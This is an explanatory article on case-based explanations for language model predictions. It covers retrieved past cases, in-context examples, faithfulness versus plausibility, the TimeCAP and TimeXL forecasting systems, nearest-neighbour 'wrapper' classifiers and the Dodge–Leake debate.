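# Explaining Language Model Predictions with Retrieved Past Cases

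## Past cases as explanations of a model's prediction

A case-based explanation justifies a prediction by showing similar past cases and their outcomes. Doctors, lawyers and loan officers often argue this way, and designers of AI systems now do something similar with language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The system retrieves past cases with known outcomes, the model predicts the outcome of a new case, and a person takes the past cases as the reason for the prediction. How much those cases influenced the prediction depends on how the system works, and a reader usually cannot tell from the cases themselves.

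In an invented example, a housing association wants to predict, whenever a tenant reports a fault, whether the repair will need one visit or two. Today a tenant reports that there is no hot water and that the boiler pressure was at zero, then fell to zero again the morning after a refill. This report is the *target*, the new example whose outcome the model must predict. The association also keeps records of finished repairs. Each record is a *case*, which consists of a description of the facts and a recorded outcome, or label. A component called the *retriever* picks the three stored cases most similar to the target.

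- Case A: no hot water, pressure at zero, nobody had tried a refill. One visit.
- Case B: no hot water, pressure fell again a day after a refill. Two visits.
- Case C: lukewarm water, pressure drops overnight. Two visits.

The model predicts two visits and writes, "A second visit is likely, because in case B the pressure also fell soon after a refill." That sentence is a *rationale*, the free text a model writes to justify its prediction. It contains an *explicit citation* because it names a case as relevant.

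A model can cite a case that had no *influence* on its prediction. A case has influence if changing or removing it, with all else fixed, changes the prediction. Suppose the model still predicts two visits after somebody rewrites case B so that it ended after one visit, and again after somebody deletes it. Then case B had no influence, even though the model cited it. The model may have connected a repeated loss of pressure with a leak through *knowledge in the weights*, which is what it learned in training and can use without any case in the prompt. Case C, in turn, may influence the prediction even though the model never mentions it in the rationale, which is called *implicit use*.

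### Finding similar cases and letting them vote

A retriever needs a measure of similarity. Many current systems use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

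This example uses embeddings of two numbers to show the arithmetic, though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands. The target is (3, 4), case A is (1, 0), case B is (4, 3) and case C is (0, 1). The scores are 0.96 for B, 0.80 for C and 0.60 for A. A fourth case, about a blocked sink, has the embedding (−4, 3) and scores 0, so a retriever that returns the top three cases leaves it out.

The simplest way to get a prediction from these cases is a *k-nearest-neighbour vote*, which predicts the most common outcome among the k most similar cases. With k = 3, the vote is two to one for two visits. Anyone can work out each case's influence by hand. If either case B or case C had ended after one visit, the prediction would have been one visit. Case A was also part of the vote, but removing it or changing its outcome would not change the prediction.

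Voting of this kind is a simpler relative of case-based reasoning, an approach to AI that goes back to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding in the early 1980s. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gave the field its standard outline, a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution after testing it, and retain the solved problem as a new case. In one of its examples, a physician is reminded of a patient from two weeks earlier and reuses the diagnosis and treatment. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) describes a medical system that goes further than a vote by adapting an old treatment plan to the new patient, tracking the patient's reaction and storing the result. HYPO, an early legal program that Aamodt and Plaza describe, used precedents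 to build arguments for both parties instead of aiming at a single answer. A language model with retrieved cases performs the first step of the cycle and part of the second. The last two steps happen only if somebody records how the prediction turned out.

### Cases in a prompt

A language model can also receive the retrieved cases as text in its prompt, before the target. Each case is then an *in-context example*, and researchers call the model's use of these examples in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with introducing in-context learning in 2020. It gives the example of a prompt that pairs "sea" with *la mer* and "oysters" with *huître*, then ends with "cheese", which the model should translate as *fromage*.

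Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, write the prediction as the label y with the highest probability P_θ(y | C, x), where x is the target, C is the set of cases and θ is the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Removing a case changes C and may shift the probabilities, but it leaves θ the same, so the model learns nothing permanent. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the same model as two classifiers, one that uses only the instructions and one that also uses the examples. If the model also predicts two visits for the boiler report without any cases, the three cases as a group did not change its answer, though one case may still have offset the effect of another.

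This arrangement does not fix how much each case counts, and the result can look quite unlike a vote. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight labelled examples and then a test item, such as a description of a dog to classify as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on the dog items fell to 12% or less, against 51–86% with balanced labels. When the labels were a mix of nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and almost none on "dog". Yet Liu also replicated a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that assigning the ordinary labels at random barely hurts accuracy, although it would make a nearest-neighbour vote unreliable. The examples affected the output partly by showing which answers were available, which is not what a reader imagines on seeing a similar case and its outcome. The models had at most 8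 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions. In one instruction-trained model, a chat format shrank the gap to 18 percentage points, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's leading systems.

Similarity is also a poor guide to usefulness. Song and colleagues took the 20 cases nearest to each target and had a second model judge which of them would help. With eight examples in the prompt, average accuracy over five text-classification datasets was 3.3 to 6.3 percentage points higher than when they used the nearest cases. Their models were also small, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) argues more generally that similar examples often have no meaningful effect on the model's decision. A high similarity score therefore cannot replace a test of whether a case influenced the prediction.

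### Three arrangements under one name

People use "case-based explanation" for systems that differ in when the cases arrive.

Some systems retrieve cases after the prediction and show them only to the reader. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a neural network that predicts house prices and a separate nearest-neighbour module that then looks for similar houses with similar prices. The module weights each feature by how much the network depends on it. One method the paper surveys for finding these weights sets a feature to zero, measures how much the network's prediction changes, and averages this over the training data. If floor area affects the predicted price a lot and the number of rooms hardly affects it, the module looks for houses of similar floor area. This ties the explanation to the model more closely than unweighted similarity would,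 provided the weights are accurate. But the displayed houses play no part in the prediction, so showing the reader different ones would not change the predicted price.

Other systems, such as TimeCAP, the forecasting system in the next section, put the cases in the prompt before the model makes its prediction, as in the boiler example. These cases can influence the prediction because they are part of the model's input. Their actual influence has to be measured, and it can differ from one target to the next.

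Other systems compute the prediction from the cases, as the nearest-neighbour vote does. Keane and Kenny leave these systems out of their survey because the case-based module makes the prediction itself rather than explaining another model's. When a neural network supplies the embeddings, a reader can check how the neighbours voted but still not know why the network placed them close to the target. A later section covers the dispute over whether cases should explain models that do not vote over neighbours at all.

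The term "post-hoc" appears in discussions of all three, but it properly describes only cases found after the prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses it for methods that people apply retroactively, and Pradeep and colleagues contrast it with "ante-hoc" methods, which build the explanation into the model. A vote over neighbours is ante-hoc. Cases in a prompt fit neither label well because they arrive after training but before the prediction. The rationale can still be post-hoc. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) class a model's explanations of itself as post-hoc because the model writes them after it has answered. The boiler output may thus combine a case that was present from the start with a sentence about that case written after the answer.

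### Examples in the training data

In the house-price system, the neighbours come from the network's own training data, so one of them may have helped to shape its weights. *Training-data attribution* is the attempt to measure this other kind of influence. This is harder in practice than deleting a case from a prompt and running the model again, because properly deleting a training example means retraining the model.

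Researchers therefore estimate the effect, and the classic tool is the influence function, which Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set out for language models in *Usable XAI*. For a training example z and a target t, it estimates how the model's error on t would change if training had counted z slightly more, so a negative score indicates that z helped. The score is −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), where L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The gradients ∇L(t) and ∇L(z) describe how the errors on t and z respond to small changes in the model's weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the training loss.

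A less computationally demanding way to attribute a prediction is to retrieve training examples whose embeddings resemble the target's, which makes attribution similar to case retrieval. But this search can miss examples that explain the prediction. In a toy example that Wu and colleagues discuss, a model learns arithmetic from "1+1=2" and "2+2=4" and then answers 100+100 correctly. Those training examples explain the answer, but a similarity search could miss them because their embeddings may be far from the target's. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that its attribution method retrieves similar pieces of training text without estimating the effect of removing them, because that calculation is intractable at the model's scale.

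*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) directly examined how far the low-compute method departs from the high-compute one, comparing 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. Agreement between different families of methods, such as gradient-based and embedding-based ones, was low and varied with the task. Even a good ranking does not settle which few examples to show a person. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) scored a selection of training examples by how well their gradients could reconstruct the gradient of the output they were meant to explain. Common ways of choosing examples often did worse than picking at random. One likely reason is that the top-ranked examples tend to be outliers that affect many outputs at once. In that paper, "example-based explanation"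 always refers to training examples, so the results do not carry over directly to cases in a prompt.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the prediction. It is *plausible* if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often fail to distinguish the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to doubt it.

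We cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by asking people whether it is good or by checking whether they decide better with it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

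Similar cases are especially open to this confusion. Case B resembles the tenant's report and ended the way the model predicts, so a plumber would find it persuasive in any of the three arrangements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's unsupported use of evidence. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Dhaini and colleagues ranked models' rationales by two published faithfulness measures and found that the two could disagree substantially. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather ask how faithful one is for a given model and task.

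For a single case in a prompt, part of the problem is whether the case influenced the prediction and whether the model cited it. The table shows the four possible combinations, using a different version of the boiler example for each.

| Combination | Boiler example |
|---|---|
| Influence and citation | Changing case B to "one visit" flips the prediction, and the rationale names case B. |
| Influence only (implicit use) | Changing case C to "one visit" flips the prediction, but the rationale names only case B. |
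| Citation only | The rationale names case B, but the model predicts two visits whatever anyone does to case B. |
| Neither | Changing or removing case A has no effect, and the rationale does not mention it. |

If the model cites a case that did not influence its prediction, the word "because" in the rationale is false as an account of that prediction. The case may still be worth reading, since a plumber can learn from case B even if it had no effect on the model's prediction. Implicit use, where a case influences the prediction without being cited, is harder to notice. The rationale may be accurate about the case it names and still leave out the one that changed the result. If that was case C and its label was wrong, nobody reading the rationale would think to check it. The model's output shows which cases it cited, but to establish whether a case influenced the prediction, somebody has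 to change the case and run the model again.

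## Forecasts explained by similar past days: the TimeCAP system

*TimeCAP* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts events such as rain and can show a similar past day as the explanation. The system puts past cases in a language model's prompt before the model predicts. For one day in New York, the paper shows the model's forecasts with and without the cases, and they differ. Judging the explanation from this difference requires knowing how the system works, because a smaller network chooses the cases and also adds its own forecast.

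### From weather readings to a forecast

The target in TimeCAP is a *time series*, a list of measurements taken at regular intervals. For New York, it is 24 hourly readings of temperature, humidity, air pressure, wind speed and wind direction. The system predicts whether it will rain in the next 24 hours.

GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2023, first turns the readings into a paragraph that also interprets them. In the New York example, GPT-4 wrote that the overnight rise in humidity "could be indicative of a passing weather front". No instrument recorded a front, so this remark comes from knowledge stored in the model's weights. GPT-4 summarises the past days in the same way, so a language model wrote the description in every TimeCAP case.

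A much smaller network, the *encoder*, then combines the summary and the original readings into one embedding, z. Its last layer turns z into a score for each possible outcome, ŷ_MM = zW, where W is a table of learned weights and MM stands for "multi-modal", meaning text and numbers together. Lee and colleagues trained the encoder on past days with known outcomes, so it can make forecasts by itself.

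The encoder also serves as the retriever. It compares the target's embedding with those of the training days and returns the closest ones:

S = {(s_j, y_j) : j ∈ NN_k(z)}

Here s_j is the summary of training day j, y_j is its recorded outcome, and NN_k(z) is the set of k training days with the smallest distance ‖z − z_j‖ to the target. Lee and colleagues set k to 5. They had 1,884 days of New York data and used 60% for training, so the retriever picks five days out of about 1,130.

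A second GPT-4 prompt contains the target's summary and the five cases with their outcomes, and the model answers with a forecast, ŷ_LLM. The system finally blends this forecast with the encoder's:

ŷ = λ ŷ_LLM + (1 − λ) ŷ_MM

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much GPT-4's forecast counts. GPT-4 names only an outcome, so its forecast enters the formula as 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. Suppose λ is 0.3, GPT-4 forecasts rain, and the encoder gives rain 0.2 and no rain 0.8. Rain then scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and no rain scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The system forecasts no rain, although GPT-4 forecast rain and may have written a rationale for it. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the encoder's scores as probabilities for simplicity.)

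### What the cases add to accuracy

Lee and colleagues tested the system on seven datasets. Three concern rain in New York, San Francisco and Houston, and two concern the S&P 500 and Nikkei 225 stock indices, where the system predicts a rise of more than 1%, a fall of more than 1%, or neither. The last two are weekly influenza records. In one, the system predicts whether the share of deaths from influenza and pneumonia will exceed its average. In the other, it does the same for the share of influenza tests that are positive.

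The TimeCAP paper reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For an outcome such as rain, F1 combines the share of rain forecasts that were right with the share of rainy days that the system predicted. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because someone who always predicted a dry day in New York would be right about 76% of the time.

The table shows F1 scores from the ablation tests in *TimeCAP* (2025), which remove or replace one part of the system at a time. The first three columns of scores are for GPT-4's own forecast.

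| Dataset | No cases | Random cases | Retrieved cases | Encoder alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.641 | 0.623 | 0.676 |
| San Francisco | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.576 | 0.632 |
| Houston | 0.544 | 0.528 | 0.578 | 0.606 | 0.614 |
| S&P 500 | 0.330 | 0.322 | 0.341 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Nikkei 225 | 0.364 | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| Influenza deaths | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.947 | 0.734 | 0.947 |
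| Influenza tests | 0.949 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.962 |

Compared with the 12 other forecasting methods in the paper, the blend had the highest F1 on five datasets, tied for first on the Houston dataset and came a close second on the S&P 500.

Retrieved cases improved GPT-4's forecasts on all seven datasets, but written summaries helped more. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.493 when it received the readings as plain numbers, in an earlier method called PromptCast. Replacing the numbers with a written summary raised the average to 0.608, adding the retrieved cases raised it to 0.642, and blending in the encoder's forecast raised it to 0.665. GPT-4 could therefore make most of its forecasts about as well without seeing any past day.

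Random cases lowered the score on five of the seven datasets, so GPT-4 usually benefited from the content of the retrieved cases and not just from seeing examples. In San Francisco, however, random cases brought GPT-4 to 0.621 and retrieved ones to 0.626, so almost any past days would have helped nearly as much as similar ones. A person shown five similar San Francisco days as the explanation would be unlikely to guess this.

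The influenza results are based on little data. Lee and colleagues had 375 weeks of death records and tested on a fifth of them, about 75 weeks, so a handful of forecasts can noticeably change the score.

### More than a count of the neighbours' outcomes

Lee and colleagues' results show that GPT-4 does not just ignore the descriptions and repeat the most common outcome among the five cases. They compared GPT-4's F1, averaged within each domain, with that of a nearest-neighbour vote over the cases their encoder retrieved.

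| Forecast | Weather | Finance | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over the retrieved cases | 0.555 | 0.338 | 0.736 |
| GPT-4 without cases | 0.591 | 0.347 | 0.896 |
| GPT-4 with the retrieved cases | 0.615 | 0.371 | 0.954 |

GPT-4 did better than the vote in all three domains. It would have scored the same if it had only counted the cases' outcomes, so its predictions must have differed from the majority outcome on some targets.

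This does not show that GPT-4 compared the descriptions carefully, as its rationales suggest it did, because it already beat the vote without any cases. It might form a view from the target's summary and what it learned in training, then use the count of outcomes to decide when the summary is ambiguous. That would also produce scores above the vote. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the outcomes while keeping the descriptions, as a later section does with refund and warranty decisions, or swapping the descriptions while keeping the outcomes.

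The choice of cases mattered. When Lee and colleagues retrieved cases with PatchTST, a forecasting network that uses only the numbers, GPT-4's finance score was 0.342, slightly below its score with no cases.

### A written rationale and a selected day

TimeCAP can explain a forecast in two ways. Lee and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to give a forecast and a rationale, which they call an *implicit interpretation*. They also prompt it to give a forecast and select the most useful or relevant of the retrieved cases, which they call an *explicit interpretation*. A person can then compare the selected day's readings with the target day's.

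These names differ in meaning from implicit use and explicit citation, though they are easy to confuse. An "implicit interpretation" in TimeCAP is a written text that can cite cases by name, as the one in the New York example does.

The target in that example is a day with rising humidity overnight, fairly stable air pressure and variable winds. Without cases, GPT-4 forecast no rain, on the grounds that the pressure was stable and no strong weather system was bringing in moisture. With the retrieved cases in the prompt, it forecast rain, citing the rising humidity and the stable pressure, which it described as "similar to the scenarios in Summary #1 and Summary #2", and noting that both of those days had ended in rain. Lee and colleagues call this kind of explanation an implicit interpretation, although here it cites two cases explicitly.

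For the explicit interpretation of the same target, GPT-4 again forecast rain and selected 4 September 2014. The paper does not identify that day as Summary 1, Summary 2 or one of the others. Selecting a case is also an explicit citation, but the prompt requires GPT-4 to name a most relevant day even if none of the days affected its forecast.

Without cases, GPT-4 treated stable pressure as a reason to expect dry weather. Once it was given two rainy days with stable pressure, it used the pressure as part of its argument for rain. *TimeXL* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that high and steady pressure typically went with dry weather in the same New York data, while high humidity went with rain. The humidity is therefore a sensible reason to expect rain, but GPT-4 may have cited the stable pressure only because the past days shared it.

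GPT-4 wrote all the summaries and tends to reuse its phrases, so some of the similarity a reader notices between days may come from its style rather than the weather. For example, the summaries of the target day and of 4 September 2014 both describe the pressure as relatively stable with slight changes.

### What the change of forecast establishes

In the New York example, GPT-4 forecast no rain without the cases and rain with them. This is good evidence that the cases as a group influenced the forecast, but it is not quite conclusive, because a language model's output often varies randomly between runs and the paper shows only one output for each prompt. Running each prompt 20 times would show whether the difference is stable.

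The example leaves open which cases mattered. With five cases there are 32 possible subsets to put in the prompt, counting the empty one, and the example covers two of them: all five cases and none. Several explanations fit equally well:

- Summary 1 alone changed the forecast, and GPT-4 cited Summary 2 because it looked similar.
- Either Summary 1 or Summary 2 would have been enough, so removing just one of them would change nothing.
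- A case that the rationale does not mention changed the forecast, which would be implicit use.
- GPT-4 responded to the number of rainy days among the five and then looked for similarities to write about.

The paper also leaves out the outcomes of the other three cases, and the rationale would read the same whether they were rainy or dry. If they were rainy too, the count alone might explain the forecast, but if they were dry, GPT-4 followed a minority of its cases, and a reader would want to know why those three counted for less.

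The average scores also don't show how often the cases change a forecast. Retrieved cases raised GPT-4's F1 in New York from 0.625 to 0.641. That small gain could come from a few corrected forecasts. It could also come from dozens of corrections and almost as many new mistakes, which would mean the cases influence many forecasts but help only modestly.

### A retriever that already has a forecast

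The encoder chooses the cases, and Lee and colleagues trained it to predict outcomes. This probably affects the explanation, although they did not test this. What follows is an inference from their formulas.

For a forecast of rain or no rain, the encoder's preference for rain is the difference between its two scores. Call it m(z), and call the difference between the two matching columns of W the vector w, so that m(z) = z · w. For any training day j,

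|m(z) − m(z_j)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖z − z_j‖

The encoder gives similar forecasts to days that lie close together in its space. Suppose m(z) is 2, so the encoder forecasts rain for the target. If ‖w‖ is also 2 and all five neighbours lie within a distance of 0.4, their values of m can differ from the target's by at most 0.8. Each is therefore at least 1.2, and the encoder forecasts rain for all five. Lee and colleagues trained the encoder to match the recorded outcomes of these same days, so most of the five probably did end in rain.

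The retrieved cases may therefore reflect the encoder's own forecast. If the encoder already predicts rain, that may be part of why it rates certain past days as similar. The blend could then count the encoder's forecast twice, once through the cases in GPT-4's prompt and once directly. A forecaster who reads "here are five similar days, and it rained on four of them" will still take this as evidence from the past that supports GPT-4's forecast.

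The neighbours' majority vote cannot always repeat the encoder's forecast, because it scores lower in every domain. Based on the ablation scores, the encoder's own forecasts average 0.602 for weather, 0.413 for finance and 0.836 for healthcare. Lee and colleagues could measure the overlap directly by counting how often the vote and the forecast agree. They could also retrieve cases with a network that was not trained on the outcomes and check whether they still help GPT-4.

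Training the retriever on outcomes teaches the encoder to ignore similarities that have nothing to do with rain, much as Keane and Kenny's house-price module gives more weight to the features that affect the price. But the neighbours in the house-price system reflect the features that the predicting network relies on most, whereas TimeCAP's cases reflect those its encoder relies on, and the rationale beside them comes from GPT-4. The five cases may therefore explain the encoder's forecast better than GPT-4's.

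### Which forecast the explanation belongs to

TimeCAP's final forecast blends the encoder's forecast with GPT-4's, but GPT-4 writes a rationale only for its own. On the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225, the blend's F1 is identical to the encoder's and higher than GPT-4's, probably because the encoder determined all or nearly all of the final forecasts. If so, GPT-4's rationale would explain a forecast that had little or no effect on the result. On influenza deaths the pattern is reversed, and the blend's score equals GPT-4's. In New York the blend scored higher than either, so the final forecast must have differed from GPT-4's on at least some days, but a user who sees only that forecast and the rationale cannot tell which ones.

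Lee and colleagues use one variant of the prediction prompt to get a rationale and another to get a selected case. Because these come from different runs of the model, the selected case cannot confirm that GPT-4 relied on it when writing the rationale. The formula behind the main forecasts has only a prediction as its output. Asking for an explanation can change what a model predicts, so GPT-4's forecast might also differ between the three prompts. GPT-4 predicted rain with both explanation prompts in the New York example, but the paper does not report how often the two forecasts agree across a whole dataset.

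It would also help to know whether GPT-4 writes the forecast or the comparison of cases first. A language model produces its text in order, so the comparison can affect the forecast only if it comes first. Lee and colleagues leave the wording of the prompts to a supplement. Their formulas list the forecast before the rationale and the selected case, but the output may not follow that order. The New York rationale opens with "The rationale for predicting rain", and Lee and colleagues describe the selected case as a reference for "post-hoc interpretation". Both details suggest that the forecast came first, but they don't confirm it.

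All the paper's evidence on interpretability comes from this single New York day. The accuracy results cover seven datasets, with five runs of each setting, but nobody measured whether the cited cases influenced the forecasts, whether GPT-4 would select the same case twice, or whether the explanations help a forecaster. In *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series*, Chang, Shi and colleagues (2026) sort papers across the field by the structure of the reasoning a system displays, and they similarly warn that these labels do not guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

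### The follow-up system

In TimeXL, the follow-up by Jiang and colleagues, the explanation comes instead from a small set of typical fragments, called prototypes, that the encoder learns. Each prototype is tied to a real piece of a training example, such as a phrase from a weather summary or a few hours of readings, and the encoder computes its forecast from how closely the target matches these fragments. The system then puts the best-matching text fragments, with their outcomes and similarity scores, into the prompt of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and again blends the encoder's forecast with the language model's.

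GPT-4o is prompted to output only the outcome. It writes no rationale and cites no case, so no text could misreport its reasons. The displayed fragments account for the encoder's part of the forecast, but GPT-4o only receives them as input, and their influence on its part is as uncertain as that of the cases in TimeCAP. The fragments raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.645 to 0.667 on the New York weather data and from 0.496 to 0.544 on a dataset of raw-material prices.

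Jiang and colleagues also found that forecasts improved as they added more relevant fragments to the prompt, and they treat this improvement as an indirect measure of the quality of the explanations. That seems too generous, because better forecasts show only that the fragments help the model as a group, and a fragment that helps on average can still be irrelevant to a particular forecast. Accuracy is a weak guide to reasoning in this area more generally. In *TemporalBench*, Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested systems built on language models in retail, healthcare, energy and physical experiments, and found that systems that made accurate numerical forecasts did not reliably reason well about context and events.

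An example from TimeXL shows how much the displayed cases can depend on wording. Before it forecasts, the system has a language model rewrite the target's summary to stress the details that proved informative in training. For one New York day, the original summary matched fragments about stable temperatures and led to a wrong forecast of no rain. The rewritten summary, based on the same weather readings, put more weight on humidity and wind, matched fragments about moisture and an approaching weather system, and led to a forecast of rain. TimeCAP's encoder also uses a summary written by a language model, so describing the same day differently could change which similar days its users see.

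## Predictions that can be recomputed from the cases

Nobody can work out GPT-4's forecast from TimeCAP's five past days. To let people recompute a prediction from the cases, a designer can use a language model only to represent the cases and leave the prediction to a procedure simple enough for a person to repeat. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) builds text classifiers this way, with labelled training examples as the cases.

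### Letting the neighbours decide

The method starts with an ordinary trained network, such as one that separates toxic statements from harmless ones. The network's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a label. Su and colleagues use that list and ignore the network's own label. They run every training example through the network once and store its list with its recorded label. They then run a new text through the same network, and the five stored examples with the closest lists vote on its label. This voting procedure is a "wrapper" around the network. Su and colleagues also tried a decision tree and a wrapper that assigns each text to the nearest of two or three clusters.

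They tested three fairly small language models on two datasets. ToxiGen contains statements that people rated for toxicity. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each original network and of the vote.

| Network | ToxiGen, original | ToxiGen, vote | e-SNLI, original | e-SNLI, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
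| BART-large | 80.9 | 81.6 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 91.0 |
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 90.9 | 90.2 |

None of the six differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the two methods can still make different mistakes. On ToxiGen, the original DeBERTa network caught 73.9% of the toxic statements and the vote caught 68.3%, though the vote raised fewer false alarms.

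The five neighbours are a faithful explanation of the vote, because anyone can count their labels and get the same prediction. They don't explain the network that the vote replaces, because its last layer computes a label from the numbers alone, without using any stored examples. Su and colleagues say this explicitly and do not try to make the vote imitate the network. If a company kept its original classifier and showed customers the neighbours, those neighbours would play no part in the prediction, just like the houses displayed by the house-price system.

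Even when the neighbours decide the prediction, a single neighbour rarely changes it. Su and colleagues deleted the nearest examples that shared the predicted label, one after another, until the prediction changed. With DeBERTa's representation, the median number of deletions was 211 on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI. When one neighbour is deleted, the next nearest replaces it and usually has the same label. The deletions also don't change the weights of the network that measures the distances, although the deleted examples helped train it.

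A full list of the cases that determined a prediction can be too long to read. One cluster in the ToxiGen training data contains 5,180 statements, all of which contributed to its label. Showing fewer cases makes the explanation easier to read but less faithful. Suppose the five repairs nearest to the tenant's boiler report took one, two, two, one and two visits, in order of distance. The vote predicts two visits, but showing only the nearest repair would suggest one. Su and colleagues found such a mismatch in their own examples, where the vote labelled a statement about government services benign but the nearest training example was harmful. They suggest displaying neighbours whose majority agrees with the prediction. That removes the visible contradiction but hides that the vote was only three to two.

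The neighbours also do not show which features made them neighbours. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) looks for explanations in terms of features, such as a small part of the input that is enough to determine the label, although it notes that people traditionally call these classifiers "self-interpretable" because they identify the training data behind a prediction.

The wrapper also worked with four larger language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ToxiGen, the vote reached 77–82% accuracy, while the models reached 56–72% when asked directly. The comparison is uneven because the vote had thousands of labelled examples and the models had none. Su and colleagues also had to put the models' numbers through a logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, and search for neighbours among its scores. With two labels, each score is in effect a single number for how toxic a statement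 seems. Two statements could therefore count as similar because the regression scored them alike, even if they have little else in common. TimeCAP's retriever may likewise tend to retrieve days for which it makes the same forecast.

### Dodge's argument and the reply

The guarantee that neighbours produced the prediction is central to a dispute about case-based explanation in general. Dodge (2022) argues in *Position* that using such explanations is "a bad idea" unless the model is a nearest-neighbour system or something similar. His main concern is *soundness*, which requires an explanation to contain nothing untrue. Explaining a prediction by similar cases implies that the model compared cases, which most models do not do. He also gives four other premises.

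Users seem to dislike explanations based on past cases. People in a study by Binns and colleagues, and in a later one by Dodge, rated them the least fair of four explanation styles. A later section discusses how people judge such explanations.

Dodge also argues that distance is only weakly connected to meaning. The same distance may matter a great deal near the boundary between two outcomes and not at all far from it. Missing features make this worse. Suppose a target is at (0, 0) and three past cases are at A (2, 2), B (3.5, 1) and C (1, 4). From nearest to farthest, the cases are A, B, C. Without the first feature, the order becomes B, A, C, and without the second it becomes C, A, B. If the association never recorded one of these features, the tenant would see a different "most similar" repair.

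The next premise is that similar cases are weak evidence for a strong claim. In Dodge's earlier work, an explanation might state that the training data contained ten people identical to the defendant, six of whom reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the predicted outcome, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. Dodge calls such explanations self-refuting. If the prediction is a majority vote among cases and the explanation shows all of them, it cannot be self-refuting, because the majority outcome is the prediction.

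Finally, the method is restrictive. It needs access to the training data and permission to show them, which private records may rule out.

Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, answers from the field of case-based reasoning. He points out that Binns and colleagues tested the explanations on car insurance, where chance plays a large part in who has an accident. Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, so people were right to be sceptical of it there. He expects it to do better in property valuation. He accepts the difficulty with distance but replies that researchers have found good similarity measures in many domains, and that a system can explain its measure to the user. He treats privacy as a topic for research and notes that other kinds of explanation have drawbacks too.

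Leake's reply on evidence, which separates trust in an answer from trust in a system, goes furthest towards settling the dispute. If similar problems have similar outcomes, past cases can support an answer regardless of how the model reached it. To support trust in the system, the choice of cases has to depend on the factors the system uses, as in Keane and Kenny's weighted search for similar houses.

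Leake and Dodge nearly agree on this second purpose. Dodge's objection is strong against presenting unconnected cases as the model's reasons, but weak against offering them as independent evidence about the target. However, the two displays can look identical. Su and colleagues defend the approach by observing that none of the case-based systems in the unfavourable user studies gave faithful explanations. That is a fair point about the systems, but participants who saw only a similar customer's record could not tell whether the explanation was faithful.

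### How close a language model comes to a vote

How a language model uses the cases in its prompt determines whether it counts as "similar" to a nearest-neighbour system in Dodge's sense.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some resemblance. Language models use a step called *attention*, which mixes information from different parts of the input. It gives item i the weight

w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

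Here q is a list of numbers for the position the model is working on, k_i is a list for item i, and d is the length of the lists. A closer match between q and k_i gives the item more weight. If the items are past cases and the model averages their outcomes with these weights, the result is a weighted neighbour vote, which statisticians call kernel regression. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes work by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy. But a model with this design doesn't have to work this way.

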